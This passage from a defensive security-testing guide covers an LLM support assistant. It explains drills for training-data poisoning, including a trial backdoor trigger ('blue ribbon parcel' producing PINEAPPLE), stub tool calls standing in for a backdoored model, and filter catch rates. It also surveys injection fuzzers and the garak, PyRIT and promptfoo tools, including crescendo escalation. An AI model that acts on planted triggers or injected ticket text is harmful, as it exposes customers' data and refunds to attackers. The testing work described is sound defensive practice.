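The 1% bound also applies only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and settings that was tested. A new model may follow instructions in tickets that the old one ignored. An extra sentence in the prompt about being helpful with orders could raise or lower the rate, and a new tool adds a route that none of the 300 runs could have taken. After such a change, the team has to start counting from zero, because adding new runs to the old total would hide a recent rise. OWASP recommends running the tests regularly, and at least before each deployment. If a vendor may update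 a model without changing its name, running a small sample of the tests every day can reveal the change.

### Drills for the training data

The register's training row is harder to test because the harm appears a month after the tickets that cause it. The team can break the path from ticket to harm into parts and test each one.

**Marked tickets.** Testers submit harmless tickets containing canaries (unique marker strings) through the public form, and staff who don't know about the test close them. At the end of the month, the testers search for each canary in the ticket system, the export, the filter's output and the training-ready file. They then remove the canaries so that the test doesn't poison the shop's model. If a canary reaches the training-ready file, text from the public form can get into the training data. If it doesn't, the testers know only that this ticket didn't get through.

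The help centre can be tested the same way. OWASP recommends adding the marked document with whatever access an attacker would realistically have, such as a wiki edit, and first checking that the search returns it. The tester then checks whether the model acts on it. Without the first check, a failed search could look like the model resisting the attack. The document should sometimes be only loosely relevant to the question, because search systems can return unexpected results. Afterwards, the tester deletes it and checks that it has also gone from the index and any cache. The equivalent test for training data is to pick one ticket and time how long it takes to list every model version trained on it.

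**Filter catch rate.** To test the script that looks for unusual phrases shared by several customers, a tester mixes 100 planted tickets into a copy of an ordinary month's tickets and counts how many of them the script flags. If it flags 80, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is roughly 71% to 87%. At a catch rate of 80%, the script would miss about eight of the scenario's forty tickets.

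The tester should report that remainder as a count, because whether poisoning succeeds seems to depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share. The tester also needs to count false alarms. A script that flags 2% of 10,000 honest tickets a month gives staff 200 extra tickets to read, and they may soon stop reading carefully. The catch rate applies only to tickets like the planted ones. A group that varies its wording, or uses a phrase that sounds like a new product, may get many more tickets past the script.

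**Trial models.** The team can train small models to find out how many tickets it takes to teach a model to respond to a phrase. It takes one month's export and adds 0, 10, 20, 40 or 80 tickets in which "blue ribbon parcel" leads to a reply containing PINEAPPLE. It trains several models for each number because results can vary a lot between training runs. It then gives every model a set of new tickets, half of them with the phrase, and counts the replies that contain PINEAPPLE.

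If 10 tickets have no effect and 40 usually work, the shop has a reason to set its limits so that a small group can't get more than about 10 tickets into a month's training. The number is only a guide, because the production model is larger and may learn differently, and a change in training settings can change the number of tickets needed severalfold. Learning to waive the photo rule may also take more examples than learning to write a word. The experiment also doesn't show whether the production model already has a backdoor triggered by some other phrase. The team should delete the trial models afterwards and never use them to draft replies.

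For the tool layer, a backdoored model is just a model that sometimes produces an attacker's tool calls. The same stub produces such calls every time without a trigger, so the tester doesn't need to know what the trigger is. In the coffee-machine scenario, the stub requests a 400-euro refund on a ticket with no photo, and the test passes if `refund` rejects the request. For a backdoor like the one in the command-line agents, the stub asks the sandbox to fetch a harmless file from the tester's own server, and the server's log should stay empty.

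Of the four drills, only this one covers the register's last row, the vendor's model. It shows what certain calls could achieve if that model had a backdoor, but not whether it has one. It also misses harm that needs no forbidden call, such as bad advice to a customer, or a 20-euro refund that the rules allow but the customer doesn't deserve.

### Programs that look for flaws

The tests so far depend on somebody having written down the assumption. Researchers have also built programs that search applications for flaws nobody listed.

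LLMSmith, which Tong Liu and colleagues published in 2024, uses static analysis, which examines code without running it. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, it traces paths from the user's input, through the model, to functions that can execute code, then uses prompts to exploit those paths. It found 20 vulnerabilities, 11 of which received identifiers in the public CVE catalogue.

Figures in *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) appear to come from an earlier version of the same work. They include 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, 12 of which allowed remote code execution. The researchers also tested 51 finished applications and found 17 of them vulnerable, 16 to code execution and one to SQL injection. A third is a high share, but it covers only the applications they chose to test in 2023 and is weak evidence about applications in general.

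Static tracing can cover code that no test runs, but it may report a path that no real prompt can follow. It may also miss a path when the program decides only at run time which function to call, as an agent does at every step.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, run the application instead. Their tool, AgentFuzz, looks for taint-style vulnerabilities, in which untrusted ("tainted") data reaches a dangerous function. The Jinja2 flaw described earlier comes from this study. AgentFuzz uses directed greybox fuzzing, which in general works like this:

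1. The fuzzer picks a target in the code, such as a function that runs commands.
2. It sends the application a batch of inputs. For an agent, these are prompts.
3. It observes which parts of the code each input reaches.
4. It keeps the inputs that come closest to the target, alters them and tries again.

The flaws it found had received 23 CVE identifiers by publication. Fuzzing has the advantage that each flaw it finds comes with an input that demonstrates it. If fuzzing finds nothing, the flaw may be absent, or the fuzzer may not have run long enough.

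It is hard to estimate what share of flaws either program misses, because nobody knows how many these applications contain, but one gap is clear from the design. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) argues that earlier tools test a single tool or a single step and therefore miss vulnerabilities that span several tools, and it applies greybox fuzzing to whole workflows. The emailed order would probably also escape a search for dangerous functions, because `get_order` and `send_email` both work as their developers intended. The flaw is that the order belongs to somebody else, which a program can't recognise unless someone has told it who owns each order.

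### OWASP's testing guide and verification standard

A team can start from two OWASP catalogues instead of inventing every test. Version 1 of OWASP's AI Testing Guide contains 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. Several match rows in the shop's register. "Testing for Unsafe Outputs" corresponds to the HTML row, and "Testing for Indirect Prompt Injection" and "Testing for Agentic Behavior Limits" both relate to the emailed order.

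The guide's grouping can mislead readers because it puts the test for fine-tuning poisoning under infrastructure and the test for poisoned training sets under the model. A reader who checks only the data tests, which cover subjects such as diversity and consent, will miss both.

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists what a secure system should have, and leaves the choice of tools open. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, the first of which covers the integrity and traceability of training data. Each requirement has one of three levels:

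- Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools.
- Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions.
- Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other targets that attract sophisticated attackers.

OWASP thinks most production systems should aim for at least level 2. Only staff use the shop's assistant, but it reads customers' addresses, so level 2 fits.

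AISVS requirement C9.4.3 is typical of the standard's wording: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A tester can check this by noting the current credential and trying to use it after the scheduled rotation date. The accompanying wiki suggests how to verify each requirement. The security consultant Beard reports in the commentary *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the standard's chapter on the Model Context Protocol covers schema validation and authorisation for each tool.

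Two other catalogues contain compact requirements on tool arguments and training data, and each shows how much a tester has to add. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, requires that "Tool-call parameters MUST be validated and sanitized against a schema before execution." For the shop, the test could be:

- Precondition: a test copy with a fake payment service and a 24-euro order.
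- Input: a stub sends three refund calls, one with the amount in words, one without an order number and one with an extra field.
- Expected behaviour: the application rejects all three before `refund` starts.
- Oracle: neither the function's log nor the payment service's log has a new entry.
- Runs: one, after each change to the code or schema.

A refund of 240 euros on the same order would satisfy the requirement because the amount is a valid number. The tester should add that call to the script and check that `refund` rejects it.

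The Secure Controls Framework's *Training Data Source & Integrity* calls for mechanisms to "validate the reliability, accuracy and integrity of training data". A team could meet this wording by pointing to a script. Integrity is the easiest part to test. After the shop has recorded the export's hash, someone changes one character in a stored ticket and starts the training job. The job should stop, and the test passes if no new model version exists. One run is enough. For accuracy, staff can compare a random sample of replies with the refund policy and report the error rate. The teapot maker's fifty true complaints about a rival would pass both tests, so the team also needs the drill with planted tickets.

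Whichever catalogue a team uses, OWASP wants it to report the threats and data sources it didn't test, and to treat those gaps as findings. For example, the shop would report that it didn't test whether the vendor's model has a backdoor.

### What garak, PyRIT and promptfoo automate

Three open-source tools can take over much of the work of sending hostile text to a real model.

| Tool | What it automates | What the shop still has to supply |
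|---|---|---|
| garak, from NVIDIA | Scanning a model with many known kinds of attack and checking the replies | Tickets written for its own tools and data |
| PyRIT, from Microsoft | Building attacks in Python, sending them and scoring the results | The attack's goal, a connection to the assistant and oracles for its tools |
| promptfoo | Generating attacks for chosen risks from a configuration file, then rewording or escalating them | A description of the assistant, a test copy and access to its logs |

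garak suits a quick comparison of two models before the shop switches. PyRIT suits a security team that wants to program its own attacks. However, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* explains that PyRIT tests behaviour that passes through a model and isn't designed to run or control real agents. The shop would have to run the assistant itself and connect the mail trap.

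Promptfoo's *OWASP Agentic AI* shows how to select tests for all ten risks on OWASP's agentic list with one line of configuration, or for a single risk such as tool misuse. One of its strategies, crescendo, starts with an innocent request and escalates over several turns. Automatic selection saves time, but a "tool misuse" scan can't include order 90002 unless someone specifies that the order belongs to customer B.

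OWASP reviewed ten testing tools in 2024, including these three, and credited none of them with covering training-data poisoning or output that contains an injection. Promptfoo has since added support for the agentic list. A tester can check the shop's HTML row without any of these tools by submitting a ticket with PINEAPPLE in bold tags and opening the reply in a browser.
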